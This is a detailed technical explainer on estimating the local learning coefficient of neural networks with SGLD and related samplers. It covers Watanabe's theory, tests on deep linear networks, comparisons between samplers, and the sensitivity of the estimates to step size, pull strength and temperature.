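A multiplicity m above 1 appears when low-loss regions cross. For the loss u²v², the low-loss region is a cross along the two axes. With u and v both between −1 and 1, the area where the loss is below ε is 2√ε (2 − log ε), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

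### Why curvature is not enough

At a regular minimum, the loss curves upwards in every direction. In each of the d directions, the loss stays within ε of its minimum over an interval of length proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. Stronger curvature makes c smaller but doesn't change the exponent. A degenerate minimum has a lower λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes 2λ as the effective dimension.

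The more familiar description of a minimum uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A standard approximation calculates the volume of the low-loss region from the Hessian's determinant. At a degenerate minimum the determinant is zero, so the approximation gives an infinite volume.

Halving the number of directions with non-zero curvature gives the correct learning coefficient for (u + v)², where the other direction is completely flat. But it gives 0 for both w⁴ and u²v², whose learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2.

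The Hessian also depends on how we write the model. Replacing w by 10w′ raises the curvature a hundredfold, although the network can compute the same functions. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables, because such a change multiplies small volumes only by bounded factors.

A low LLC doesn't necessarily mean that the network computes a simple function. Lau and colleagues show this with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1:

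f(x) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x)

Let f₁ be the identity function and f₂ a random lookup table. At w = 1 the model computes the identity, and the LLC is 1/2. At w = 0 it computes the random table, and the LLC is only 1/16, because small changes in w near zero hardly affect w⁸. The LLC therefore measures how precisely the weights of this particular model must be set. It is an open question whether it measures anything more than that in real networks.

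### The link to free energy

Singular learning theory is the branch of statistics that studies models, such as neural networks, in which different parameters can give the same predictions. It uses algebraic geometry to describe the posterior near degenerate minima, where the usual Gaussian approximations fail.

Its central quantity is the free energy, which decided between the pentagon and the hexagon in the toy model. For a region U of weight space, this is

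F = −log ∫ exp(−nLₙ(w)) p(w) dw

where the integral runs over U, p is the prior and Lₙ is the average loss on the n training examples. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, gives the expansion for large n:

F = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

The λ log n term comes from the volume of low-loss weights. In the integral, the factor exp(−nLₙ) suppresses weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. The remaining volume is about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m is 1, so its negative logarithm is λ log n plus a constant. With 1,000 examples, raising a region's LLC by 10 lowers its probability as much as raising its average loss by 0.069. With a million examples, the equivalent rise in loss is only 0.00014.

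*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, replacing the loss with an agent's shortfall in reward. The posterior it uses, like the ordinary one, is an idealisation of how networks train.

Mathematicians calculate λ exactly by changing variables until the loss is a product of powers. For the loss u² + v², substituting v = us gives u²(1 + s²), and the change of variables multiplies each small area by |u|. A variable with power 2k in the loss and power h in the area factor gives the ratio (h + 1)/(2k), which for u is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. λ is the smallest ratio over all variables and all the substitutions needed to cover the region. Here λ is 1, which matches d/2 for two parameters.

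Watanabe uses this method to find that a small neural network with the loss (ab + c)² + a²b⁴ has λ = 3/4, half the value for a regular model with three parameters. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables. Exact values for large models are known only in a few special cases, such as deep linear networks, so researchers usually have to estimate the LLC by sampling.

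### From volume to average loss

Let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀) be the excess loss, and draw weights near w₀ with a density proportional to exp(−nβK(w)), where β is the inverse temperature. Write t for nβ. The normalising constant is

Z(t) = ∫ exp(−tK(w)) dw = ∫ exp(−tε) dV(ε)

If V(ε) = cε^λ, this integral equals a constant times t^(−λ). Differentiating log Z with respect to t gives minus the average of K, so the average excess loss is λ/t. Multiplying by t gives the estimator:

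λ̂ = nβ (E[L(w)] − L(w₀))

This means that a sampler can find the exponent without measuring any volumes. All it has to do is record the loss.

We can check the formula on the density exp(−aw⁴). Integrating by parts gives

∫ exp(−aw⁴) dw = ∫ 4aw⁴ exp(−aw⁴) dw

Dividing both sides by the left-hand integral gives 1 = 4E[aw⁴], so the average of aw⁴ is 1/4 for any a. The same calculation for aw² gives 1/2. In the earlier Gaussian example, SGLD gave 1.8 for the average of aw², so it would have overestimated the LLC by a factor of 3.6.

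When the multiplicity m is above 1, the estimate converges slowly as nβ grows. Cullen and colleagues derive that it is too low by (m − 1)/log(nβ), ignoring smaller terms. For u²v² on the square from −1 to 1, the true LLC is 0.5, but a perfect sampler would return about 0.38 at nβ = 600 and 0.44 at nβ = 1,000,000.

### Watanabe's theorem

The derivation so far used the loss over all possible data, but a sampler only has the training loss. Watanabe deals with this by setting β = β₀/log n, where β₀ is a constant. The average training loss over the posterior is then

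E[nLₙ(w)] = nLₙ(w₀) + λ (log n)/β₀ + Uₙ √(λ (log n)/(2β₀)) + a remainder that stays bounded

Uₙ is a random variable with mean zero that depends on which training examples were drawn. Rearranging shows that the estimator equals λ plus an error that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(log n). With β₀ = 1, the first two terms match the free energy, which Watanabe wanted to estimate.

The theorem requires the weights to lie in a closed, bounded set with w₀ in its interior, and the prior to be smooth and positive around w₀. The log-likelihood must be an analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. ReLU networks don't satisfy this because their outputs have kinks.

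Another condition compares the best weights with other weights whose loss is nearly minimal. The best weights' average advantage in log-likelihood must be at least a fixed multiple of their average squared advantage. This holds if the model is regular or can reproduce the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it's unclear whether the condition is reasonable for real data, and they note that the theory's conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

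With β₀ = 1, the temperature is T = log n, so the posterior is warm. For n = 5,475, nβ is about 636 and T is about 8.6, so each training example counts as about 0.12 of an example. In the cold posteriors that often improve predictions, each example counts as more than one. Their better predictions are therefore no reason to estimate the LLC at a low temperature.

At the warm temperature, β is 1/log n, which meets two requirements as n grows. The product nβ must be large so that the samples stay where the volume formula is accurate, and β must be small so that chance features of the training set have little influence.

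For a regular model with d parameters that can reproduce the true distribution, the learning coefficient is d/2. If we know w₀ exactly, the estimate averages about (d/2)(1 − β) over different training sets. This is zero at β = 1, however many parameters the model has, so β = 1 is unusable. At β = 1/log n, the estimate is on average about 12% too low with 5,475 examples and about 7% too low with a million.

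There are also ways to estimate λ without knowing the loss at w₀. Watanabe proves that we can compare the average loss at two temperatures, which cancels the unknown term. Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, uses the variance of the loss instead of its mean:

λ̂ = (nβ)² Var(Lₙ(w))

For the density exp(−aw⁴), the variance of aw⁴ is also exactly 1/4.

### The estimator as an algorithm

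Lau and colleagues turned the theorem into a method that scales to large networks. With w* for the trained weights and η for the step size, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the full training loss Lₙ(w*) and start the chain at w = w*.
2. Draw a batch of training examples and record its average loss at the current w.
3. Update the weights using the gradient of the same batch loss and a standard Gaussian vector z: w ← w − (η/2) [nβ ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η z
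4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually for thousands of steps.
5. Discard the losses from the burn-in, average the rest, and calculate λ̂ = nβ (average loss − Lₙ(w*)).

The pull of strength γ is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on w* with standard deviation 1/√γ for each weight. Reusing the batch losses saves computation because the sampler already calculates them to get the gradient.

Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the recorded loss is completely flat. The chain starts near the bottom of the loss, so if the loss is still slowly rising, the estimate is too low. In their tests, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

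To choose the step size, they calculate how often an accept-reject step would accept the moves, though they don't actually reject any, and aim for an acceptance rate of 90% to 95%. Their instructions for values outside this range are reversed. Low acceptance is a sign of numerical error, so the step size should be reduced, not increased.

### Where practice departs from the theorem

The theorem assumes a bounded neighbourhood, but a Gaussian pull has no boundary. Lau and colleagues show that the average loss still matches the free energy of the distribution with the pull. They conjecture that the coefficient of this free energy equals the LLC under suitable conditions on γ.

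Some conditions on γ are necessary. As Hennick and De Baerdemacker explain, enlarging a neighbourhood can't raise the learning coefficient, because the most degenerate minimum in the neighbourhood determines it. Suppose the loss is u²v⁴ and the trained weights are u = 0, v = 1. Near this point, the loss behaves like u², so the LLC is 1/2. But the minima along the line v = 0 have an LLC of 1/4, and the Gaussian always gives some probability to the region around that line. For any fixed γ, a perfect sampler's estimate therefore tends to 1/4 as nβ grows, although a large γ can delay this so long that it doesn't matter in practice.

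The trained weights may also not be at a minimum, especially in the middle of training. Cai (2026) calculates in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* that for a linear loss with gradient g, the estimator returns −(nβ)²|g|²/γ. With nβ = 636, γ = 1 and |g| = 0.01, that is about −40, which is impossible for a true LLC. The variance formula returns +40 for the same loss, so a positive estimate doesn't prove that the chain started at a minimum.

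Several errors come from having finite data. One is the shortfall of (d/2)β in the regular example. Another comes from using the training data twice, first to find w* and then to measure the loss around it. Training lowers Lₙ(w*) below Lₙ(w₀), which raises the estimate. In a regular model, the two errors cancel on average. Watanabe warns that in a singular model the difference between the two losses can be much larger, and advises against substituting the fitted weights for w₀. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from doing so in deep linear networks, where the true learning coefficient is known.

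Researchers don't always use β = 1/log n. Cullen and colleagues, for example, treat nβ as a setting to choose, and suggest measuring at several temperatures and extrapolating to remove the error caused by the multiplicity. But if nβ keeps growing while the training set stays the same, the estimate approaches the LLC of the training loss instead of the LLC of the loss over all possible data. These can differ. If the loss over all possible data is w⁴, its LLC is 1/4, but if chance features of the training set add 0.01w², the LLC of the training loss is 1/2. The estimate would stay near 1/4 at moderate values of nβ and approach 1/2 at very large ones.

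Finally, the theorem applies to exact posterior averages, while SGLD has the biases from finite steps and batch noise described earlier. The chains can also be far too short to reach their stationary distribution. On the image classifier ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷. A weight that doesn't affect the loss would typically move only about 0.024 over the run, although its standard deviation in the target distribution is 1. That is harmless for a weight that never matters, but the chain also moves too slowly in directions where the loss rises gently, so those directions contribute too little to the estimate.

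Batch losses add noise to the recorded values. This noise largely averages out of the mean but inflates the result of the variance formula. Cai measures the noise by evaluating several batches at the same weights, then subtracts it. At one point in the training of a small digit classifier, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance estimate. The correction doesn't remove the sampler's own bias.

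### The LLC of one attention head

A language model of the transformer type contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, define an LLC for a single head. They split the trained weights into v*, the weights of the head, and u*, all the others. They then freeze u* and apply the volume definition to v alone. The sampler's target becomes

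p(v) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(u*, v) − (γ/2)|v − v*|²)

The algorithm is the same as before, except that each SGLD step changes only the head's weights. The result is the weight-refined LLC.

The refined LLCs of a network's parts don't have to add up to the LLC of the whole. For the loss (u + v)², freezing either weight leaves a square in the other, so each part has an LLC of 1/2, and so does the whole. For the loss u²v² at u = v = 0, freezing either weight makes the loss flat in the other, so each part has an LLC of 0, but the whole has an LLC of 1/2. A low refined LLC for one head therefore doesn't show that the head has little effect when other weights change too.

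Wang and colleagues also define a data-refined LLC, which uses different data, such as computer code, to measure the loss and run the sampler. This makes it harder to assume that the trained weights are at a minimum, because a model trained on general text usually won't have the lowest possible loss on code alone. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how far the model's predictions move from the trained model's when the weights change. That distance is never negative and is zero at the trained weights, so those weights are an exact minimum. The resulting LLC describes how tightly the weights must stay in place to preserve the model's current predictions, correct or not.

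## How accurate are the estimates where the true value is known?

In deep linear networks, where the true LLC is known, well-tuned samplers come close to it on average, even with 100 million parameters. But the right step size depends on the sampler and the network, and the remaining error depends on how degenerate the minimum is. In a small family of nonlinear networks where the exact answer is also known, SGLD's estimates were 10% to 75% too low.

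### Where exact values come from

The changes of variables that give an exact LLC always exist, but they are usually impractical to find for models with more than a few weights. Researchers have found them for some mixture models and some networks with one hidden layer. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, noted that nobody had found them for a deep nonlinear network.

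Deep linear networks are the exception among large models, because a true value can be calculated for them. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, which is equivalent to multiplying it by a single matrix, their product. Its loss is still degenerate, because many sets of matrices have the same product. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest LLC among the optimal weight settings. The formula depends only on the layer widths and the rank of the target matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output.

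Later that year, Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi described the geometry of the whole set of optimal settings. Their results let researchers calculate the LLC at any of these settings from the ranks of the individual matrices and of the products of neighbouring matrices.

A small example is a two-layer linear network with 2 × 2 weight matrices and a target of zero. Up to constant factors, the loss is the sum of the squares of the four entries of W₂W₁. The network has eight weights, so a regular minimum would have an LLC of 4.

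One optimal setting is W₁ equal to the identity matrix and W₂ equal to zero. Near this point W₁ is invertible, so we can replace the entries of W₂ with the four entries of W₂W₁ as coordinates. In these coordinates, the loss is a sum of four squares and doesn't depend on W₁. Each square contributes 1/2, so the LLC is 2.

At another optimal setting, both matrices are zero, and Aoyagi's formula gives an LLC of 3/2. The product is also zero when both matrices have rank 1 and W₂ maps every output of W₁ to zero. Three numbers determine such a W₁ and two more determine W₂, so these pairs form a five-dimensional set. The loss rises in the remaining three directions, so the LLC at these pairs is half of three, or 3/2. Some of these pairs lie arbitrarily close to the setting where both matrices are zero, and the most degenerate minima nearby determine that setting's LLC.

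Both settings compute the same function, but one has an LLC of 2 and the other 3/2.

### The first large tests

Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million parameters. They used each network to label 100,000 or a million random inputs, then ran SGLD from the network's own weights for 10,000 to 50,000 steps. The estimates were close to Aoyagi's values in every size class. Starting the chain from weights found by SGD did not make the estimates less accurate.

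These results describe only the runs that finished. Lau and colleagues report 99 or 100 runs in each class up to a million parameters, but 93 at 10 million and 54 at 100 million. They attribute the smaller numbers to limited computing resources and to chains that diverged, but don't say how many runs each removed. They also had to reduce the sampler's step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ as the networks grew.

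The labels contained no noise, which made the test easier. The true weights fitted every training example exactly, so the training loss and the loss over all possible data had the same minimum. In a regular model, this would remove the shortfall of (d/2)β described earlier. Estimates for networks trained on real data don't have this advantage.

### SGLD against an exact sampler

Furman and Lau also tested SGLD on a nonlinear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. Since they couldn't calculate its true LLC, they compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). MALA is the full-data Langevin algorithm with the accept-reject step added, so its stationary distribution is correct.

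The two samplers' estimates agreed almost exactly on data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. SGLD, with batches of 32, was much faster on the larger data sets. Its batch noise and lack of an accept-reject step evidently had little effect on the estimates in this setting.

The agreement doesn't show that either estimate was correct. Both samplers started from the same weights and used the same step size, so chains that were too short would have made both estimates too low. The labels again had no noise, so every example's gradient is zero at the true weights and small close to them, which makes batch noise weaker than it would be with noisy labels. In the earlier Gaussian example for SGLD, noise in the data made batch noise the largest source of error.

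Furman and Lau ran two further checks. In the first, they divided one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and multiplied the next layer by it, which leaves the network's function and its true LLC unchanged. The estimates stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling. But they had adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match the rescaling, which makes the sampler behave almost as it would on the original network. The result is reassuring about the estimates' consistency but provides little evidence that they are accurate.

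In the other check, they followed deep linear networks through training. With small starting weights, such a network learns its target one direction at a time, so the rank of its product matrix rises in steps. Each drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. The chains had only 100 steps, and the researchers were looking for changes in the estimate rather than testing its absolute value. They also replaced the training labels with each intermediate network's own outputs, so each chain started at a minimum.

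### Testing against a lower bound

The large tests had a weakness that both papers acknowledge. They compared each estimate with Aoyagi's value, which is the smallest LLC of any optimal setting, but the chain started from a randomly chosen setting whose LLC might be higher. Lau and colleagues expected the difference to be small but weren't certain.

In the 2 × 2 example, an estimate of 1.5 at the point where W₁ is the identity would match Aoyagi's value but be 25% too low. The difference can be smaller in wider networks. For example, suppose a network has three layers of width 10, where the first and third matrices are invertible and the middle one has rank 5. The LLC at that point is 50, because all 100 entries of the product are independent coordinates, but the smallest LLC for the same target is 46. If estimates at this point were compared with 46, a perfect estimate would appear almost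 9% too high, and one that was 8% too low would appear exactly right.

The early tests are good evidence that SGLD gets roughly the right value across a huge range of model sizes, but they don't show whether it is accurate to within a few percent.

### Five samplers and two kinds of minimum

Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this problem by generating weights whose LLC they could calculate. Within each network, every layer had the same width. They built each weight matrix from ones and zeros to have a chosen rank, then randomly mixed the coordinates between layers, which changes the weights but not the LLC.

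Their "special" points are the most degenerate optimal settings, like the point where both matrices are zero in the 2 × 2 example. Aoyagi's value is the exact LLC at these points, so they could test networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Their "generic" points have randomly chosen ranks and are usually less degenerate. Finding the LLC of a generic point requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited these networks to roughly 10,000 parameters.

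They tested five samplers: plain SGLD, SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning (RMSPropSGLD), AdamSGLD, SGHMC and SGNHT. AdamSGLD works like RMSPropSGLD but also averages the gradients over recent steps. SGNHT works like SGHMC but adjusts the friction as it runs.

Each test used 100 networks and a million training examples. The researchers ran a single chain of 50,000 steps per network and used only the last 5,000 for the estimate. They calculated the starting loss on one batch of 500 examples instead of the full data set, so any noise in the labels would have added random error to every sampler's estimates.

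### Accuracy at different step sizes

For the special points, Hitchcock and Hoogland plotted the average relative error against the step size. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. This is a weak test, because steps that are too small leave the chain close to its start and give low estimates, while steps that are too large cause numerical errors and give high ones. The average error will therefore usually pass through zero somewhere in between. The width of the range of good step sizes matters more, because someone working on a real network can't see which step size gives zero error.

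Plain SGLD did poorly by this standard because many of its runs failed at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. That average covers only the runs that didn't fail, which may not be typical. AdamSGLD and RMSPropSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

Individual errors can also be large when the average error is near zero, since an estimate that is 50% too high cancels one that is 50% too low. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore compared the average error with the spread of the errors, leaving out settings where 10% or more of the runs failed. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD again did best. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, smaller at 100 million, and less certain at 100,000.

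Another practical advantage of RMSPropSGLD is that users can tell when its step size is too large, even if they don't know the true value. Its estimates jump to several orders of magnitude above d/2, the highest possible LLC for a model with d parameters, and the recorded loss shows large spikes. AdamSGLD's estimates get worse gradually, and its loss may still look normal.

### Errors that depend on degeneracy

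The researchers then compared special and generic points in the small networks, using the step size that gave each sampler its best average accuracy.

| Sampler | Generic points | Special points |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low, with more spread |
| RMSPropSGLD, AdamSGLD | Consistently too high, with little spread | Slightly too high at most, with more spread |
| SGHMC, SGNHT | Accurate | Similar accuracy, with more spread |

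Larger steps didn't correct SGLD's underestimation at the special points and mainly caused more runs to fail. SGHMC and SGNHT performed best overall in these small networks, although RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did better at the special points of larger networks. Nobody knows which sampler is best at the generic points of a large network.

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates at generic points. One possible cause is the missing correction term described earlier. Without it, a chain spends too long where the gradients are steep, which would raise the average loss. But this doesn't explain why the special points are largely unaffected.

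When researchers compare two points, both kinds of error exaggerate the difference. Suppose a network moves from a generic point with an LLC of 50 to a special one with an LLC of 46. If SGLD is right at the first point and 10% too low at the second, its estimates fall from 50 to 41.4. If RMSPropSGLD is 10% too high at the first point and right at the second, its estimates fall from 55 to 46. Both estimated falls are more than twice the true fall of 4.

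### Getting the order right

Many studies only need to know whether the LLC rises or falls, which a constant percentage error would not change. Hitchcock and Hoogland measured how often a sampler ranked two networks correctly by LLC. In the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did so reliably over a wider range of step sizes than the other samplers. They also ranked the networks well at some step sizes that were too small to give accurate values.

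This is encouraging for studies of relative changes, but the networks in the test were easy to tell apart. In the class with about 10 million parameters, widths ranged from 500 to 2,000. The LLC grows roughly with the square of the width, so some true values were more than ten times as large as others. The LLCs of two checkpoints from the same training run may differ by only a few percent. A fairer test would keep the architecture fixed and vary only the ranks of the matrices.

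### An attention head with no known answer

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on a small language model, an attention-only transformer with four layers of eight heads each, trained on text from the Pile. They estimated the weight-refined LLC of individual heads at several stages of training, using four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003.

For the head whose results are shown, RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves over training at different step sizes, while SGLD's curves were less consistent. RMSPropSGLD's loss also had fewer spikes. When the steps were too large, RMSPropSGLD failed outright, but SGLD could still return believable numbers.

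The researchers conclude that RMSPropSGLD's advantages carry over to language models. This is well supported for stability, but they couldn't check accuracy because the language models' true LLCs aren't known. In the linear networks, RMSPropSGLD's estimates at generic points had little spread but were still too high, so consistent curves don't show that the estimates are accurate. RMSPropSGLD also rescales its steps by the size of the gradients, so its step sizes aren't directly comparable with SGLD's, and part of SGLD's disadvantage may come from the range of step sizes chosen.

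### How far linear networks resemble transformers

Like transformers, deep linear networks have many layers, millions of weights and large sets of weight settings that compute the same function. But in these tests the network could reproduce its target exactly, and the sampling chain usually started from an exact minimum of the loss. A language model can't predict text perfectly, and researchers often estimate its LLC before training has finished.

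Linear networks also lack one kind of degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that a linear network's LLC always equals half the number of directions in which the loss rises, counted at the most degenerate minima nearby. This is why three directions gave an LLC of 3/2 in the 2 × 2 example. In other models, half the number of directions is only an upper bound. For example, the loss w⁴ rises in one direction, so the bound is 1/2, but its LLC is 1/4.

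Such flat-bottomed directions are harder to sample. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, and a chain on the loss w⁴ has to cover a region about 16 times as wide as on w². A random walk needs about 270 times as many steps to do that. A sampler that passes every test on linear networks could therefore still be too slow for a network with this kind of minimum.

### Exact answers for nonlinear networks

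New mathematical results from 2026 make harder tests possible. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* applies its algorithm to networks that square their outputs between layers. Every layer uses the same 2 × 2 matrix, whose entries depend on only two parameters, u and v:

W = [ u + v, u² ; u², v² ]

The paper compares exact LLC values with SGLD's estimates. For example, with one layer and a target of zero, the loss behaves like (u + v)² + 2u⁴ + v⁴. The square contributes 1/2 to the LLC. Only fourth powers remain along the line u + v = 0, and they contribute 1/4, for a total of 3/4.

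| Layers | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD also underestimated the LLC in every completed run with third or fourth powers in place of squares, and it failed numerically on the largest of these networks.

The researchers used the same settings throughout, and they acknowledge that SGLD is sensitive to them. With a step size of 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, the injected noise alone moves a parameter by only about 0.3 over the whole run. In the five-layer network, the loss shrinks like the 62nd power of the entries of W, so it is almost flat over a wide region. The chains may have stopped before reaching the steeper parts. A better-tuned sampler would probably be more accurate, but when the true value is unknown, users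 might not notice that their chains were too short.

The algorithm took 0.05 seconds for one layer, compared with nearly eight minutes for SGLD on different hardware. But for some of the deeper networks, the exact calculation didn't finish within an hour. It is also limited to two parameters, so researchers could use it to check a large model only if they froze all but two of the model's weights.

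*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on the LLC for networks with one hidden layer. The formula counts how many numbers from a list can be added, in order, without exceeding a limit, and twice the LLC is at most this count. For example, consider a network with one input, one output and three hidden units that uses the smooth activation function swish, where the target and all the weights are zero. The three input weights set the limit at 3, and the list is 1, 2, 4 and so on, following the powers in the expansion of swish. The first two numbers add up to 3, so the count is 2 and the LLC is at most 1, compared with 3 for a regular model with six weights.

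With a single input, Kurumadani's formula matches the known exact values. With more inputs, it can exceed the true value. For the 2 × 2 linear example with both matrices at zero, it gives 2, but the LLC is 3/2. Because the formula gives an upper bound, it could be used to detect estimates that are too high, but not SGLD's underestimates.

The result closest to a transformer concerns part of an attention head. Two matrices A and B, each with d rows and k columns, determine which positions the head attends to, and only their product ABᵀ matters. Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, freeze the rest of the model and let it learn from a teacher with the same structure. If the teacher's product has rank k and any change to the product would alter the predictions, the LLC is

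λ = (2dk − k²)/2

The two matrices contain 2dk weights, but A and B can change in k² directions without changing their product. For the head size in Hitchcock and Hoogland's language model, d is 256 and k is 32, so the LLC would be 7,680. A regular model with the same 16,384 weights would have an LLC of 8,192, which is only 7% higher. A sampler would need an error well below 7% to show that it had detected the degeneracy.

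## How much do the estimates depend on the sampler's settings?

The sampler's settings alone can change a network's LLC estimate by orders of magnitude, so researchers usually fix the settings and compare only estimates made with them. These comparisons can still be misleading, because the same settings distort the estimates for different networks by different proportions.

The user has to choose the step size η, the number of steps, the batch size, the strength γ of the pull towards the trained weights, and nβ.

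### The pull and the temperature

If the loss is quadratic near the trained weights, we can calculate what a perfect sampler would return. Suppose the loss rises by ½μu² in a direction with curvature μ, and write a for nβ. The target distribution in that direction is a Gaussian with precision aμ + γ, so the average of u² is 1/(aμ + γ). Multiplying the average rise in loss by a and adding up all the directions gives a formula that Ji and colleagues use:

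λ̂ = ½ Σ aμ/(aμ + γ)

Every curved direction contributes ½ to the true LLC, however slight its curvature. Its contribution to the estimate is almost ½ if aμ is much larger than γ, ¼ if aμ equals γ, and almost nothing if aμ is much smaller.

A network with 1,000 steep directions of curvature 1 and 1,000 shallow ones of curvature 0.001 has a true LLC of 1,000. With a = 100 and γ = 1, the steep directions contribute 495 and the shallow ones 45, for an estimate of about 540. Raising γ to 100 reduces the estimate to about 250, nearly all of it from the steep directions. Lowering γ to 0.01 raises the estimate to about 954.

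Only the ratio of nβ to γ matters in this formula, so multiplying nβ by 100 has the same effect as dividing γ by 100. In a real sampler, the two changes have different effects. A larger nβ makes the target steeper, which requires smaller steps, while a smaller γ weakens the pull on the chain and lets it drift further away, possibly to a region of lower loss. Cullen and colleagues advise raising nβ before adding any pull, because the pull changes the distribution being sampled. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 and warn that a very strong pull can overwhelm the gradient of the loss.

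When γ is much larger than every aμ, the formula reduces to (a/2γ) Σ μ, so the estimate measures total curvature instead of counting directions. Flat-bottomed directions are even more sensitive to the pull. If the loss rises as cu⁴ along such a direction, the direction should contribute ¼, but under a very strong pull it contributes about 3ac/γ². Doubling γ then divides its contribution by four.

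### Step size, chain length and batch size

A real chain starts at the trained weights and has to spread out from there. The table shows the average estimate for the example network at the end of 1,000 SGLD steps with full-data gradients, a = 100 and γ = 1. A perfect sampler would return 540.

| Step size | From steep directions | From shallow directions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 315 | 0.5 | 315 |
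| 0.0001 | 496 | 5 | 501 |
| 0.001 | 508 | 30 | 538 |
| 0.01 | 662 | 46 | 708 |
| 0.03 | 2,041 | 46 | 2,087 |

With the smallest steps, the chain has not finished spreading even in the steep directions, so the estimate is too low. With large steps, numerical error inflates the steep directions' contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − η(aμ + γ)/4), and the chain diverges above a step size of about 0.04. The nearly perfect result at a step size of 0.001 is partly luck, because an excess of 13 from the steep directions cancels most of a shortfall of 15 from the shallow ones.

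A model with 2,000 parameters can have an LLC of at most 1,000, so a careful user would reject an estimate of 2,087. The estimate of 708 is below that limit and looks reasonable.

Longer chains correct the shortfall but not the inflation. In directions where the loss hardly rises, a short chain acts much like a strong pull. If t is the step size times the number of steps, the chain behaves roughly as if γ were at least 1/t, even if the user has set it lower.

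Small batches raise the estimate because their noise multiplies the variance in each direction by about 1 + ηa²σ²/(4m), where m is the batch size and σ² is the variance of one example's gradient in that direction. With a = 100, σ² = 1 and a step size of 0.001, batches of 10 inflate each direction's contribution by 25% and batches of 100 by 2.5%. Since a is squared, doubling nβ without changing the step size quadruples this excess.

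### Why estimates can be negative

If the trained weights are not at a minimum, the chain can move to nearby weights with lower loss. Its average loss may then fall below the starting loss, which makes the estimate negative.

Suppose the loss is ½(u − b)² with b = 0.2, but the chain's start and the centre of the pull are both at u = 0. The starting loss is 0.02. With a = 100 and γ = 1, the target is centred at 0.198, almost at the true minimum, and the average loss is about 0.005. The estimate is 100 × (0.005 − 0.02), or about −1.5, although the true LLC is 0.5. The random spread contributes +0.5, and the fall in loss between the start and the target's centre contributes −2.

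Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull when estimates are negative, while warning that each remedy can stop the chain from exploring properly. In this example, a stronger pull only hides the problem. The estimate approaches zero, reaching −0.3 at γ = 1,000 and −0.03 at γ = 10,000, because the chain can hardly move.

A positive estimate can contain the same error. If the network also had ten correctly centred directions of curvature 1, they would contribute about 5, and the total would be about 3.4. This estimate would look plausible even though the true LLC would be 5.5.

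### One trained network, very different estimates

Cullen and colleagues tested the settings on a network that had learned addition modulo a prime. They were studying grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only much later. Changing only γ and the SGLD step size, with the same trained model, changed the estimates by orders of magnitude.

They describe the relationship between γ and the estimate as log-linear at each step size, and attribute it to a less restricted sampler being able to reach more volume. The quadratic formula is more specific. It makes the estimate proportional to 1/γ under a strong pull, and under a weak pull the estimate should level off. Variation over orders of magnitude therefore suggests that many of the estimates came from settings where most directions counted for much less than ½.

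The researchers conclude that exact comparisons between estimated and theoretical LLCs are difficult. In their main experiments they fix nβ at 30 and γ at 5, and treat the absolute values of their LLC estimates as meaningful only up to a scale that depends on the estimator. For their baseline training set of about 1,120 examples, Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n would give an nβ of about 160.

These settings also affect how we should interpret one of Cullen and colleagues' findings. The estimated LLC closely followed the trace of the Hessian (the total curvature) until the end of grokking. After that, the trace rose while the LLC estimate kept falling. They suggest that the network was becoming simpler while its remaining directions became sharper.

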